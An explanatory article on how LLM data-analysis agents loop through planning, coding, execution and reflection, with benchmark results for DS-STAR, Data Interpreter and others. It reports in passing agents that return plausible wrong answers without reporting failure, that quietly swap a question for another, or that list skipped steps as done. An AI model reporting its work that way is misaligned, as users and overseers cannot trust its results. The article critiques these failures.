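# How LLM data analysis agents plan, run code, observe and reflect in a loop, and how the loop fails

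## The loop and its states

A data analysis agent is a program that answers questions about a dataset by repeatedly writing code, running it, reading the output and choosing the next step until it has an answer or stops without one. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes the code and interprets the results. The harness is ordinary software that sends the model its context, runs the code, returns the output and enforces limits on steps and time. For example, a user might ask which card scheme had the most fraud last year and give the agent files or a database. The agent returns a number, table, chart or short report. One pass through the cycle is an iteration, or round. The full record of a run, with every message, script and output, is its trajectory.

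The term covers a wide range of systems. Sun, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-based Agents for Statistics and Data Science*, include tools that work in conversation with a user as well as tools that take one instruction and do the rest alone, on jobs from exploring a table to building a predictive model. Large firms already rely on them. Uber's QueryGPT handles over 1.2 million queries a month, and thousands of OpenAI employees use an internal agent that covers 70,000 datasets, according to Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*

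### Why a loop

A table of a few dozen rows can be pasted into a language model's prompt. Company tables are stored in databases and, as Ma and colleagues point out, rarely fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. One dataset in their benchmark has 2,754 tables, and another has 95 MB of free-text records on software vulnerabilities. The tasks in *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) come with an average of 493 MB of data each. The model therefore never sees most of the data, only what its code prints, and often not all of that. In Ma and colleagues' set-up, any result longer than 10,000 characters goes to a file, which the agent then has to read back.

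A single script could still do the job if the model knew beforehand what the script should contain, but often it can't know this. Suppose a question about book ratings involves books in one database and reviews in another. One database writes a book's identifier as bid_123 and the other as bref_123, so a plain join matches nothing. The agent has to look at a few rows from each before it can write the code that reconciles them. The hard questions in *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) are built around this kind of dependence. To work out how a merchant's fees would change if it switched business category, an agent has to combine payment records, a file of fee rules and a manual that defines the terms. A common failure was to start calculating before reading the relevant part of the manual.

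The loop helps only if some output exposes the problem. Ma and colleagues scrambled a key column in a dataset on US government spending and ran agents with and without a note about the damage. With the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (in Anthropic's Claude Code harness) made about 54 tool calls per attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 49. Without it, the figures fell to 39 and 23. The agents never discovered the damage, stopped investigating sooner and returned wrong answers.

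More rounds are also not necessarily better. Across the whole benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 30 model calls per question, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23, and GPT-5.5 (in OpenAI's Codex harness) 16. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the three, and it typically wrote one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and added up the results. The models and harnesses differed, so this working style may not explain its accuracy. Still, the loop can be short once the agent knows what the data look like.

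### The state machine

The loop is easiest to analyze as a state machine, a set of named states with rules for which state may follow which. Real systems divide it differently. Sun, Zhong and colleagues divide it into planning, iterative execution and termination. Wang and Liu, in *Understanding Agentic AI Systems for Data Analysis*, separate planning, execution and monitoring but warn that these interleave and can run at the same time. Dividing the loop into more states makes it easier to say where a run went wrong.

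| State | Who acts | Input | Output | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Model | The question, a description of the data, the trajectory so far | The next step, or a list of steps | Code |
| Code | Model | The step to carry out | A script or database query | Execute |
| Execute | Harness | The script, plus any variables left from earlier steps | Printed text, files, charts, or a traceback (Python's error report) | Observe |
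| Observe | Harness | The raw result | The observation: what the model will actually receive, often shortened | Reflect |
| Reflect | Model, or a separate checker | The question, the plan, the observation | A verdict: repair, continue, replan or stop | Code, plan, finish or abandon |
| Finish | Model, then harness | The trajectory | The answer | Nothing, unless the harness rejects the answer and the loop resumes |
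| Abandon | Model or harness | A dead end, or a limit on steps, time or money | An error message or a partial answer | Nothing |

Reaching a limit can also move a run directly to "abandon" from any other state. A run continues after a code crash because the traceback becomes an observation like any other.

The agent gets new information about the data only through "execute" and "observe". In every other state the model reworks text it already has, so a bad plan or an overly favorable assessment can last several rounds if the agent doesn't run the code that would contradict it. Reaching "finish" is also weak evidence of success. Sun, Zhong and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and harness. Eleven finished at least 94.8% of their runs, but none of the twelve scored above 48.8%.

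In code the loop is very short. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, prints the complete loop of Ark, a small research agent for programming tasks, in 18 lines. Adapted to data analysis, and with the states marked, it comes to this:

```
function analyse(question, data_description, max_steps):
    history = [question, data_description]
    kernel  = start_python_session()
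    repeat up to max_steps times:
        reply = model(history)              # reflect, plan, code
        if reply is a final answer:
            return reply                    # finish
        result = kernel.run(reply.code)     # execute
        observation = shorten(result)       # observe
        append reply and observation to history
    return "step limit reached"             # abandon
```

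A single call to the model covers three states at once. Liu, Abulawi and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications*, write the same thing as two equations. At step *t* the model receives the task and the history *H*, and returns a thought *T* and an action *A*; the tool then returns an observation *O*:

*T*ₜ, *A*ₜ = LLM(Task, *H*ₜ₋₁)
*O*ₜ = Tool(*A*ₜ)

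The harness adds the triple (*T*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *O*ₜ) to the history and the next step begins. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to send the history every time. The history gets long and expensive to send, so many harnesses shorten it. Ark, for example, sends only the last four iterations in full, with a summary of the earlier ones.

The Python session in the pseudocode is a persistent kernel, as in a notebook, so variables survive from one step to the next. The agent therefore has two memories, the text history and the variables in the kernel, and they can stop matching. For example, the line that filtered a table may drop out of the history while the filtered table stays in the kernel under its old name.

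### An example

Take a file of 1,000 orders and the question "What is the mean order value?" The model has seen the file's name and nothing else. Its first script loads the file, prints the size and the column names, and then guesses at a column:

```python
import pandas as pd
orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
print(orders.shape, list(orders.columns))
print(orders["order_value"].mean())
```

The harness runs it and returns two things:

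```
(1000, 4) ['order_id', 'customer_id', 'date', 'amount']
KeyError: 'order_value'
```

There is no column called order_value. On the next call the model has the traceback and the real column names in front of it, and its verdict is "repair". The table is still in the kernel, so the second script needs only one line:

```python
print(orders["amount"].mean())
```

This prints 94.95. On the third call, the model treats the question as answered and returns a mean order value of 94.95, which the harness passes to the user. The run went through every state in the table except "abandon" and used three model calls and two executions.

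The number is wrong, but nothing the model received showed this, because the code ran normally, the column is the right one and 94.95 is a believable price for an order. The reason for the mistake comes later, in the discussion of reading output. Such mistakes are called silent errors, and this one is far more harmful than the crash on the first script.

### Three ways of building it

The pseudocode above is a ReAct loop, in which one model alternates written reasoning, an action and the observed result. *ReAct* (2022) introduced the name, from "reasoning" and "acting". Earlier agents picked from a fixed set of actions *A*. ReAct enlarged that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, so the agent can also "act" by writing a thought. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the context and influences what the model does next. The states remain implicit,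 because a thought might contain a verdict on the last result, a new plan, both or neither, and the harness can't reliably detect which. According to *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), most single-agent systems for data science follow this design. Valente also found it in Codex CLI and OpenCode, two widely used coding agents far larger than Ark.

A second design also uses a single model, but the prompt requires labelled fields. Every reply in Ark must contain a Thought, an Action and an Action Input. It must not contain an Observation, because observations come from the harness and any that the model writes are made up. When a reply breaks the format, Ark requests one correction and ends the run if the next reply is also malformed. A designer who wants each verdict on record can add a field for it. This design overlaps with plain ReAct, and Ark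 is itself a ReAct agent, but here software reads the labels and enforces them.

Enforcing a format gives the model one more thing to get wrong. Valente dropped two open Qwen models partly because they did not follow the protocol. In tests by Sun, Zhong and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes left out the tags that Smolagents, a general-purpose agent library, requires around code, and the runs then hit the same parsing error repeatedly. Egg and colleagues found that some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, scored near zero with a standard ReAct prompt until they were given a separate one.

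The remaining option is to write the state machine in code, with a separate model call for each state, each with its own prompt and possibly its own model. *DS-STAR* (2025), for example, uses one call to judge whether the plan so far is enough and another to choose how to amend it. Liu and colleagues compared this kind of design with a ReAct agent on one engineering problem, which was to use about 25,000 measurements to predict the point at which heat transfer from a reactor's fuel rods breaks down. A supervisor running OpenAI's o3 handed work to a coder and a "tuner" that repaired failed scripts, both running GPT-4.1. Each system did the whole job ten times. Average prediction error was almost identical (250.4 against 251.1 kW/m²), and seven of the supervisor system's runs were free of errors, compared with six of the ReAct agent's. But the supervisor system used 11,287 tokens (the word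 fragments that models process and providers charge for) per run, while the ReAct agent used 35,311.

Liu and colleagues credit the saving to specialisation, but the fixed order of steps may explain as much of it. Their supervisor builds, trains and evaluates the model in an order the programmers set in advance, so it does little work to decide what to do next. An agent answering a question like the one about book identifiers has no such order to follow.

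The written thoughts also may not do what their inventors hoped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's gains in AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the test problem, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. This result counts against the thoughts more than against the loop, because running code on a file gives the model facts it could not have got any other way.

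The details of a harness can matter more than its general design. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.7% in Smolagents and 31.6% in Codex, though Sun, Zhong and colleagues class both as ReAct-style. A harness also suits some models and not others. Codex produced the best single result, with Kimi-K2.5, but averaged 40.1% over the three models tested. DA-Agent, a harness made for data science, averaged 45.1%, ahead of Claude Code (43.9%) and just behind Smolagents (45.9%), so the paper's conclusion that general-purpose harnesses beat DA-Agent is too broad.

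### How the design developed

ReAct appeared in October 2022 as a general method for language-model agents. OpenAI brought the code-running part of the loop to the public in 2023 with ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, which ran Python in a closed-off environment on files that users uploaded. It was released in alpha in March and reached paying subscribers in July, according to Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023). *Data Interpreter* (2024) breaks a project into a graph of dependent tasks and each task into executable actions, and when a task fails, it can rebuild only the affected branch. Since then, general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can read files and run any kind of command, have also come into use for data analysis, and researchers now test them on data questions alongside the specialised tools.

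### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these agents comes from four benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. DABstep and DAB (the Data Agent Benchmark of Ma and colleagues) are unrelated despite their similar names. LongDS (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *LongDS-Bench*) differs from the other three because its unit is the turn. A turn is one user request, for which the agent may take up to 40 steps before the next request arrives.

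| Benchmark | Size | What the agent faces | Best score in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DABstep | 450 questions, 72 easy and 378 hard | Payment records, fee rules and manuals from the payments company Adyen | 14.55% on hard questions (o4-mini, basic Python loop, early 2025) |
| DAB | 104 queries, 17 datasets, 4 database systems | One question whose data sit in at least two databases, with mismatched identifiers or facts buried in text | 57% (GPT-5.5 in Codex) |
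| AgenticDataBench | 344 tasks, 15 domains | Long jobs on large files, 102 of them from the business of Ant Group | 48.8% (Kimi-K2.5 in Codex) |
| LongDS | 68 tasks, 2,225 turns | Sessions of about 33 linked requests, where later ones depend on earlier results | 48.45% (Gemini 3.1 Pro in a ReAct loop with a persistent kernel) |

The percentages are not comparable across rows. DAB reports pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, estimated from five attempts per query. Its checking scripts accept a response that contains the right answer even if it also contains wrong statements. AgenticDataBench gives partial credit. DABstep's 378 hard questions are variations on only 23 core questions, with the month or merchant changed, so an agent that misunderstands one rule can get many of them wrong. DABstep's 14.55% is now only of historical interest, and models newer than those in the other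 three rows are already in use.

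## Planning the analysis

A typical question on DABstep's payment data asks for the three countries with the highest average transaction value among one merchant's payments on the NexPay card scheme in the last quarter of 2023. A good plan is to load the payments file, filter it to that merchant, that card scheme and dates from 1 October, average the amounts by country and take the top three. Current models can easily code each of these steps. If the plan leaves one out, the code still runs and prints three countries, with no sign to the user that they are wrong.

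In a run that *DS-STAR* reproduces, a ReAct agent wrongly concluded that the card scheme NexPay did not appear in the file. It noted in a code comment that it would treat the question as flawed, then averaged the merchant's payments across every card scheme. The script did what the agent had decided to do, so better code would not have helped.

### How much to plan in advance

An agent can write its whole plan before it runs anything, or it can plan one step at a time, looking at each result before planning the next step. Wang and colleagues found both kinds of planner in their survey. Some systems combine the two by writing a full plan and revising it when something goes wrong.

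A plan fixed in advance takes only one model call to write, and a person can check it before any code runs. Early steps can also prepare for later ones, for instance by keeping a column that step five will need. A fixed plan suits work with a known order, such as the build, train and evaluate sequence on the reactor data in the previous section. But the model writes the plan when it knows least about the data. For the two book databases with mismatched identifiers, a fixed plan would have a step to join them but none to make the identifiers match, so every later step would work on an empty table.

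Planning one step at a time avoids this, because the planner sees each result before it writes the next step. ReAct agents work this way, usually without a separate written plan. Without a list of what remains to be done, the agent can stop early or forget a condition in the question. Later steps also build on an early mistake unless some part of the loop can go back and remove it.

Revising the plan after each step does not always work better than following a fixed plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared several planning designs on a text game of household chores, two web-navigation benchmarks and a set of software bugs, using three models. The agent that revised its plan after each step beat the agent with a fixed plan in seven of the twelve combinations of benchmark and model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it did better on all four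 benchmarks, though by less than three points on three of them. With Qwen3.6-35B, the agent with a fixed plan repaired 30.3% of the bugs, and the agent that revised its plan repaired 23.9%. None of these benchmarks involves data analysis, where the result of one step often decides what the next should be, so revising the plan after each step may help more there.

### Data Interpreter's task graph

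*Data Interpreter* describes the best-known system that writes a full plan and then revises it. The model turns the user's request into a set of tasks. For a project that predicts the working state of a machine, for example, these might range from data exploration and outlier detection to model training and charts. Each task has a description, a type, a status, the feedback from its execution and a list of the tasks it depends on. The dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no task depends on itself, directly or indirectly, so the harness can always find an order in which to run them.

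The harness then repeatedly selects a task, has the model write code for it, and runs the code. If the code crashes, the model is given the error and rewrites the code, up to a set number of attempts. The harness then marks the task as a success or a failure. After a failure, the model writes a new task graph. The harness sorts the new tasks by dependency and compares them in order with the old list to find the first task that differs. It keeps the finished work before that task and replaces the rest.

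With this design, the model sees the results that the current task depends on instead of the entire history, and a failure late in the project does not send the agent back to the start. On Kaggle machine-learning problems with GPT-4 (the 1106 preview version), Data Interpreter scored 0.95 on average at a cost of $0.84, while OpenDevin, a general coding agent, scored 0.88 and cost $3.01. Adding the revisable graph to a ReAct version raised the average score by 0.48, to 0.85, though the ReAct version used simplified prompts and may have been a weak baseline.

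Data Interpreter's context can still grow too long. On InfiAgent-DABench, a set of 257 questions about CSV files, it scored 73.55% with GPT-4 (the 0613 version), slightly below the 75.21% the model scored alone, because the record of the run outgrew the context window. With GPT-4o, which has a longer window, Data Interpreter scored 94.93%, against 75.92% for the model alone.

A bigger problem is that a task counts as successful whenever its code runs. In the NexPay example, a task that averages the payments of every card scheme would run, get the status "success" and pass its table to the tasks that depend on it. The graph would not change, because the model writes a new one only after a failure.

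DS-STAR's developers tested Data Interpreter on DABstep with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It solved 3.44% of the hard questions (13 of 378), while a plain ReAct agent with the same model solved 10.05% (38). But the graph-based agent scored higher than ReAct on the easy questions, with 72.22% against 69.44%, and slightly higher on KramaBench, a benchmark of 104 tasks over large collections of files, with 31.32% against 30.31%.

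### DS-STAR step by step

DS-STAR (Google Cloud and KAIST, September 2025) plans one step at a time and can undo earlier steps. Let *q* be the question, *D*₁ to *D*ₙ the data files, *p* the plan, *s* the code and *r* the output of running it. Each role below is a separate model call.

1. The analyser writes a script for each file that opens it and prints its main properties, such as column names and data types for a table or a summary for a text. The output is the file's description: *d*ᵢ = exec(analyser(*D*ᵢ)). Below, *d* stands for all the descriptions together.
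2. The planner writes a single first step, such as loading a file: *p*₀ = planner(*q*, *d*).
3. The coder turns the step into code, and the harness runs it: *s*₀ = coder(*p*₀, *d*) and *r*₀ = exec(*s*₀).
4. The verifier judges whether the plan is enough to answer the question: *v* = verifier(*p*, *q*, *s*ₖ, *r*ₖ), where *k* is the number of the round. The verdict is "sufficient" or "insufficient", and "sufficient" ends the loop.
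5. After "insufficient", the router decides what to do: *w* = router(*p*, *q*, *r*ₖ, *d*). It returns either "Add Step" or the number *l* of a faulty step. If it returns a number, the harness cuts the plan back to {*p*₀, …, *p*ₗ₋₁}.
6. The planner writes one new step from (*p*, *q*, *r*ₖ, *d*), and the harness adds it to the end of the plan.
7. The coder writes a script for the whole plan so far, *s*ₖ₊₁ = coder(*p*, *q*, *s*ₖ, *d*). The harness runs it and the loop returns to step 4.

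If no plan has been judged sufficient after 20 rounds, DS-STAR answers from the plan it has. The discussion of stopping covers lower round limits. A final call puts the answer into the requested format, for instance by rounding to two decimals. When a script crashes, a debugger call repairs it. The debugger receives the file descriptions along with the traceback, because a traceback can name a missing column without listing the columns that exist.

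The analyser runs a script for each file because the usual alternative, pasting the first few rows into the prompt, does not work for manuals or other text without rows. When there are more than 100 files, DS-STAR passes on only the descriptions closest in meaning to the question.

An invented run on the NexPay question might go as follows. The payments file has several country columns, including issuing_country for the bank that issued the card and ip_country for the buyer's internet address. The question specifies ip_country.

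| Round | Plan that the code carries out | Verifier | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *p*₀: load the payments | insufficient | Add Step |
| 1 | *p*₀; *p*₁: keep the merchant's NexPay payments from 1 October | insufficient | Add Step |
| 2 | *p*₀; *p*₁; *p*₂: average by the card's issuing country | insufficient | 2 |
| 3 | *p*₀; *p*₁; new *p*₂: average by ip_country | insufficient | Add Step |
| 4 | *p*₀; *p*₁; *p*₂; *p*₃: sort and take the top three | sufficient | – |

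After round 2, the harness deletes *p*₂ and the planner writes a new one.

The developers chose to delete *p*₂ and have the model generate a new step, rather than have it correct *p*₂ directly. They found that a model asked to revise a specific step often wrote an overly complex replacement, which the router then flagged again in the next round. Deleting the step relies on the randomness in the model's output to produce something different. None of their ablations (tests that remove one part of the system at a time) edits a step in place, so the choice rests on their own observation.

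Cutting back the plan also removes the correct steps that came after the faulty one. If the router finds a mistake in *p*₁ of a six-step plan, the agent needs at least five more rounds to get back to six steps. Each script carries out the whole plan, so variables from a deleted step do not linger as they can in a persistent kernel, but the harness has to rerun the early steps every round. The planner still receives the output of the faulty plan, which helps it avoid the same mistake, but the coder also still receives the old script, which could bring the faulty code back.

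DS-STAR and Data Interpreter repair plans in much the same way, by keeping the beginning and rewriting the rest. The main difference is that Data Interpreter repairs a plan only when a task fails, whereas DS-STAR can do so when a result merely looks wrong or incomplete.

### What each part of DS-STAR adds

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DS-STAR solved 45.24% of DABstep's hard questions, compared with 41.01% for Amity DA Agent, the best earlier entry with the same model. The developers also compare their result with 12.70% for what they call the model alone. This label is misleading because the figure comes from the baselines of Egg and colleagues, who gave every model a Python tool and let it work in steps.

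The ablation used the same model and benchmark:

| Version | Easy questions | Hard questions | Hard questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DS-STAR | 87.50% | 45.24% | – |
| Without the analyser | 75.00% | 26.98% | 69 |
| Without the verifier | 83.33% | 34.66% | 40 |
| Without the router (can only add steps) | 79.17% | 39.95% | 20 |

The biggest loss came from removing the file descriptions, which are information for the planner, not a planning method. The router's contribution is the least certain. DABstep's hard questions come in families of about 16 variations, so a gain of 20 questions could come from little more than one family.

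The "no verifier" row combines two changes, because the model wrote a full plan at the start instead of one step at a time, and the system accepted the plan if its code ran. The 10.6-point drop could come from either change. Two other experiments hint that losing stepwise planning mattered more than the quality of the judging. DS-STAR still solved 42.59% of the hard questions when the small model Llama 3.1 8B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro only in the verifier role. It scored 43.92% when the verifier saw the question and the plan but not the code or its output. A weak verifier may still help just by returning "insufficient" and forcing another step, so these results don't fully separate the two changes.

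The same row also casts doubt on the developers' explanation for Data Interpreter's 3.44%. They blame its use of successful execution as the test of correctness, but their own version without a verifier used the same test and scored 34.66%. Much of the difference may come from the file descriptions. Data Interpreter's context selection could also matter if a rule that an early task read in the manual did not reach the later task that needed it, but nobody has tested this.

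DS-STAR is slower and more expensive to run than ReAct. On ten development questions, it averaged 12.7 model calls, $0.23 and about 176 seconds per question, while ReAct averaged 7.1 calls, $0.09 and 73 seconds.

DS-STAR's lead is much smaller on other benchmarks. On KramaBench it scored 44.69%, and DA-Agent, which uses a ReAct-like loop, scored 39.79%. On DA-Code, a set of 500 data science tasks, DS-STAR scored 38.5% and DA-Agent 37.0%, and DA-Agent did better on the data-cleaning tasks. DS-STAR's results also depend on the model. It solved 43.12% of DABstep's hard questions with GPT-5 and 28.57% with DeepSeek-V3, though a ReAct agent using DeepSeek-V3 solved only 5.56%.

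In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) independently reran DS-STAR with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and got 22.8% on the hard questions, about half the original figure. DS-STAR was still the strongest existing system they tested on DABstep. Their own system, RADAR, checks the agent's operations against what it has already observed in the data, and it reached 47.1%. The different model probably explains much of DS-STAR's lower score, but the temperature setting may have contributed. Yan and colleagues ran all systems at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same output every time it gets the same input, and DS-STAR relies on random variation to get a better step after a cut.

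In the rerun, 580 of DS-STAR's runs across three benchmarks scored zero, and 405 of these returned a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting any failure. Most of the 405 had presumably passed the verifier.

### What DABstep scores mean now

DS-STAR's score is no longer close to the top. In September 2026, *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) reported that the two best validated entries scored 89.95% and 87.57% on hard questions. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* has stopped validating new entries because a second version of the benchmark is on the way, but it still accepts unvalidated ones.

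The leading entry on DABstep did much of its planning before the test. According to Ye, its developers checked candidate helper functions against the benchmark's known answers. The rules do not forbid this. The description fits NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026), which announced first place for an agent that generates reusable tools. Such a system in effect prepares a fixed plan for each type of question. This works well on DABstep because its questions repeat: Ye counted 113 distinct question shapes, and 12 of them cover half the benchmark. A company whose users ask new kinds of questions every week would gain less from it.

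Ye reports that other credible named entries score roughly 20% to 26%, including one from Adyen with GPT-5.4 (22.2%) and one from Hugging Face with Claude 4 Sonnet (19.8%). GPT-5.4 is the newest model Ye names among them, so these figures do not show how well the latest models would do.

Most of the hard questions depend on one rule about fees. Each row of the fee table lists the conditions under which a fee applies, and an empty field means the fee applies to every value. An agent that takes an empty field to mean "unknown" will match payments to the wrong fees and get a plausible but wrong total. Egg and colleagues similarly found that agents usually applied formulas that the manual stated outright, but often failed on rules that it only implied or that combined several statements.

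Putting the manual in the prompt does not solve this. Ye gave four models the same knowledge in two forms, either as text pasted into the prompt or as a "data contract", a file of definitions that the agent could look up one at a time. Depending on the model, 39% to 98% of the SQL queries submitted by agents with the contract included every fee condition the task needed, compared with 3% to 9% for agents with the pasted text. When Ye removed the contract's explanations but kept the lookup tools, accuracy on hard questions fell by 26 to 36 points. So the planner needs the rule itself, supplied when it writes the step that uses it.

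With the full contract, the models solved 55.1% to 77.4% of the 332 hard questions in Ye's set. These scores may be too high, since the one model that Ye reports as scored against the benchmark's own hidden answers got 51.9%.

Ye also found that better models were better at applying one known rule, but all four models tested had trouble combining it with further steps. Ye turned the contract into ready-made database views, which answered 176 of the questions without a mistake. On these questions, agents that had to work out the query themselves fell short by 39 points with the weakest model and 5 points with the strongest. On questions that needed further reasoning on top of the same fee rules, all four models fell 40 to 54 points short, with no clear improvement from weaker to stronger.

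### Planning errors in small models

Small open models also seem to fail mainly at planning. In *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested several of them, mostly versions of Qwen2.5, as ReAct agents on QRData, which has 411 questions on statistics and causation, and DiscoveryBench, which has 239 tasks from real research fields. GPT-4o-mini then sorted a sample of 354 wrong responses by how they differed from a correct trajectory. Most came from higher-level mistakes, such as forming a wrong hypothesis or stopping too early, and only a small fraction came from faulty code.

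This does not mean that the models coded well. Qwen2.5-7B's average code error rate was 34.64% on QRData and 54.25% on DiscoveryBench. But when code crashes, the agent gets a traceback and can try again, whereas a badly planned step returns a normal result. The loop corrects many coding mistakes before the final answer but leaves planning mistakes in place, so a sample of wrong final answers will contain more planning mistakes. The labels also come from a small model, and "planning" is a broad category that covers most mistakes that are not bugs.

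Other results support the conclusion. A version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for code scored 36.50% on QRData, below the general version's 39.71%, and also scored slightly lower on DiscoveryBench.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that understanding the data is not the main obstacle, but their evidence for this is weaker. Adding column names, data types and sample rows to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 6.57% to 7.54% on QRData and from 0.42% to 1.26% on DiscoveryBench. The DiscoveryBench scores amount to one and three tasks out of 239, and scores that low can hardly show whether the information helps. By contrast, DS-STAR's file descriptions added 18 points on DABstep, with a much stronger model and files that are hard to understand without their manual.

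Their experiment on the number of turns is easy to misread. They trained Qwen2.5-7B further on example conversations of different lengths and then tested it:

| Length of training conversations | Examples | QRData | DiscoveryBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (2–3 turns) | 1,034 | 47.68% | 23.85% |
| Medium (4–5 turns) | 3,559 | 49.15% | 18.83% |
| Long (6 or more turns) | 1,020 | 47.94% | 18.41% |
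| All of them | 5,613 | 48.66% | 15.00% |

On QRData, the best and worst rows differ by about six questions. On DiscoveryBench, the short conversations worked best and the full collection worst, even though it contained all the others. In a separate comparison with 1,020 examples of each kind, medium-length conversations generally did best and a mixture of lengths did worst. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training data should not mix lengths at random. The experiment varied the training data, not the number of rounds the model could take, so it doesn't show that an agent should stop after five rounds. The later discussion of unseen errors covers how stronger models fail on DAB.

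### Plans that agents do not follow

An agent may not carry out the plan it writes. Oota and colleagues had models choose a type of plan and write it out, then gave the plan to an ordinary ReAct loop. A rule-based checker counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even with other actions in between.

On three of the four benchmarks, agents kept their plans in 12% to 45% of runs. The paper's summary gives 22% to 45%, which leaves out Gemma-4-26B's 12.1% on software bugs. On WebArena, the web-navigation benchmark, agents kept their plans in 42% to 68% of runs. They kept longer plans less often. In the household game, the three models kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

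The measure is rough. Two people who judged 100 runs from the household game agreed with each other only weakly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and the checker agreed with them about as weakly. The measure also counts every skipped step as a failure, even if the step turned out to be unnecessary or the agent had a good reason to change its plan.

Agents did better when the program enforced the plan. Oota and colleagues wrote a separate executor for each type of plan, so that code decided what ran next. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the household game, the success rate was 48% when the agent only had the plan in its context, 56% when the program enforced a fixed plan, and 63% when the agent replanned after each step. It reached 84% with a coordinator that passed subgoals to workers, and 92% with a search that carried out several plans and picked the best result. On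 software bugs, the best executor raised the success rate from 36% to 44%.

Some of this improvement comes from extra attempts, because searching over several plans gives the agent several tries at the same task. Three retries with the coordinator solved 96% of the household tasks. Models were also poor at choosing the type of plan. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the type itself, it solved 72% of those tasks, 20 points below the search.

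Oota and colleagues did not test data analysis, where a skipped step would be harder to notice. In the household game, an agent can't take out the knife without opening the drawer, but a data analysis agent that skips "remove refunded orders" still gets a total, and its report may list the step as done. DS-STAR and Data Interpreter reduce this risk by having the model write code for specific steps in the plan, although the harness cannot guarantee that the code does what the step describes.

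Rating how good a plan looks is also of limited use. Oota and colleagues had Gemma-4-26B rate plans for the household game from 0 to 3, and the correlation between rating and success was never above 0.181. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans averaged 2.84 for the ordinary ReAct loop, which succeeded 48% of the time, and 2.53 for the search, which succeeded 91% of the time. Most average ratings fell between 2.4 and 2.9, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation unlikely, so a stricter judge might predict success better.

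## Writing and running the code

After choosing a step, the agent has to express it in a form the harness can run. Most data analysis agents write Python or SQL, and the harness runs whatever they write. The alternative is a fixed set of tools, functions that programmers write and test in advance. The model picks a tool and fills in its settings. For the file of orders in the first section, the tool might be called column_mean, and the model would supply only the file name and the column "amount".

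### Free-form code and fixed tools

A menu of tools restricts the agent to operations somebody foresaw, but it also rules out some mistakes. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (Lee, Jourdain and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for ParaView, a program scientists use to analyse and display simulations, such as the flow of air over a wing. The model has 38 tools. One measures the layer of slow air next to the wing's surface and returns its thickness as a number. All the tools work on the same ParaView session, so each can build on the results of the last.

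The model never writes ParaView commands itself, so it cannot call a function that does not exist. The tools have default settings, which makes a forgotten setting less harmful. The model can still choose the wrong analysis, so the system includes a file of expert notes on which tools suit which question and in what order to use them. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, the notes did not change which tools the model picked, but they helped it interpret the results.

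A model that uses fixed tools may still guess names. In one run, the model passed the field name "Pressure" to a tool, but the field was named "p" in the data, and the tool returned nothing. Developers also have to maintain the tools. When an update to ParaView moved one function, they had to change the tool that relied on it. Adding a second area of analysis, with four tools, took about 400 lines of Python and a 60-line file of notes.

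Lee and colleagues argue that generated scripts are the wrong approach for scientific analysis. One reason they give is that a script written for one simulator's column names can run on another simulator's files and produce empty or wrong results. Another is that a script runs once and returns nothing for the model to reason about. The second objection applies to systems that write a script and stop, but not to an agent that reads the output and writes another script. Lee and colleagues did not test their system against such an agent.

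*Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with ParaView-MCP, an earlier and simpler set of ParaView tools. Each system attempted each of 15 tasks ten times, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results from 0 to 100.

| System | Model | What the model writes | Score | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
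| Codex | GPT-5.2 | Any code or command | 69.0 | 775,000 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Any code or command | 66.4 | 346,000 |
| ChatVis | GPT-5.2 | ParaView scripts | 37.3 | 8,000 |
| ParaView-MCP | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Calls to fixed tools | 30.5 | 147,000 |

With the same model, Claude Code scored more than twice as high as the fixed tools and used 2.4 times as many input tokens. Freedom to write code can't fully explain the higher score, because ChatVis also writes code and scored only 37.3. The general coding agents' ability to explore the files and keep debugging may matter as much. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a wider benchmark of scientific visualization, also found that general coding agents beat most specialised ones and typically used more tokens.

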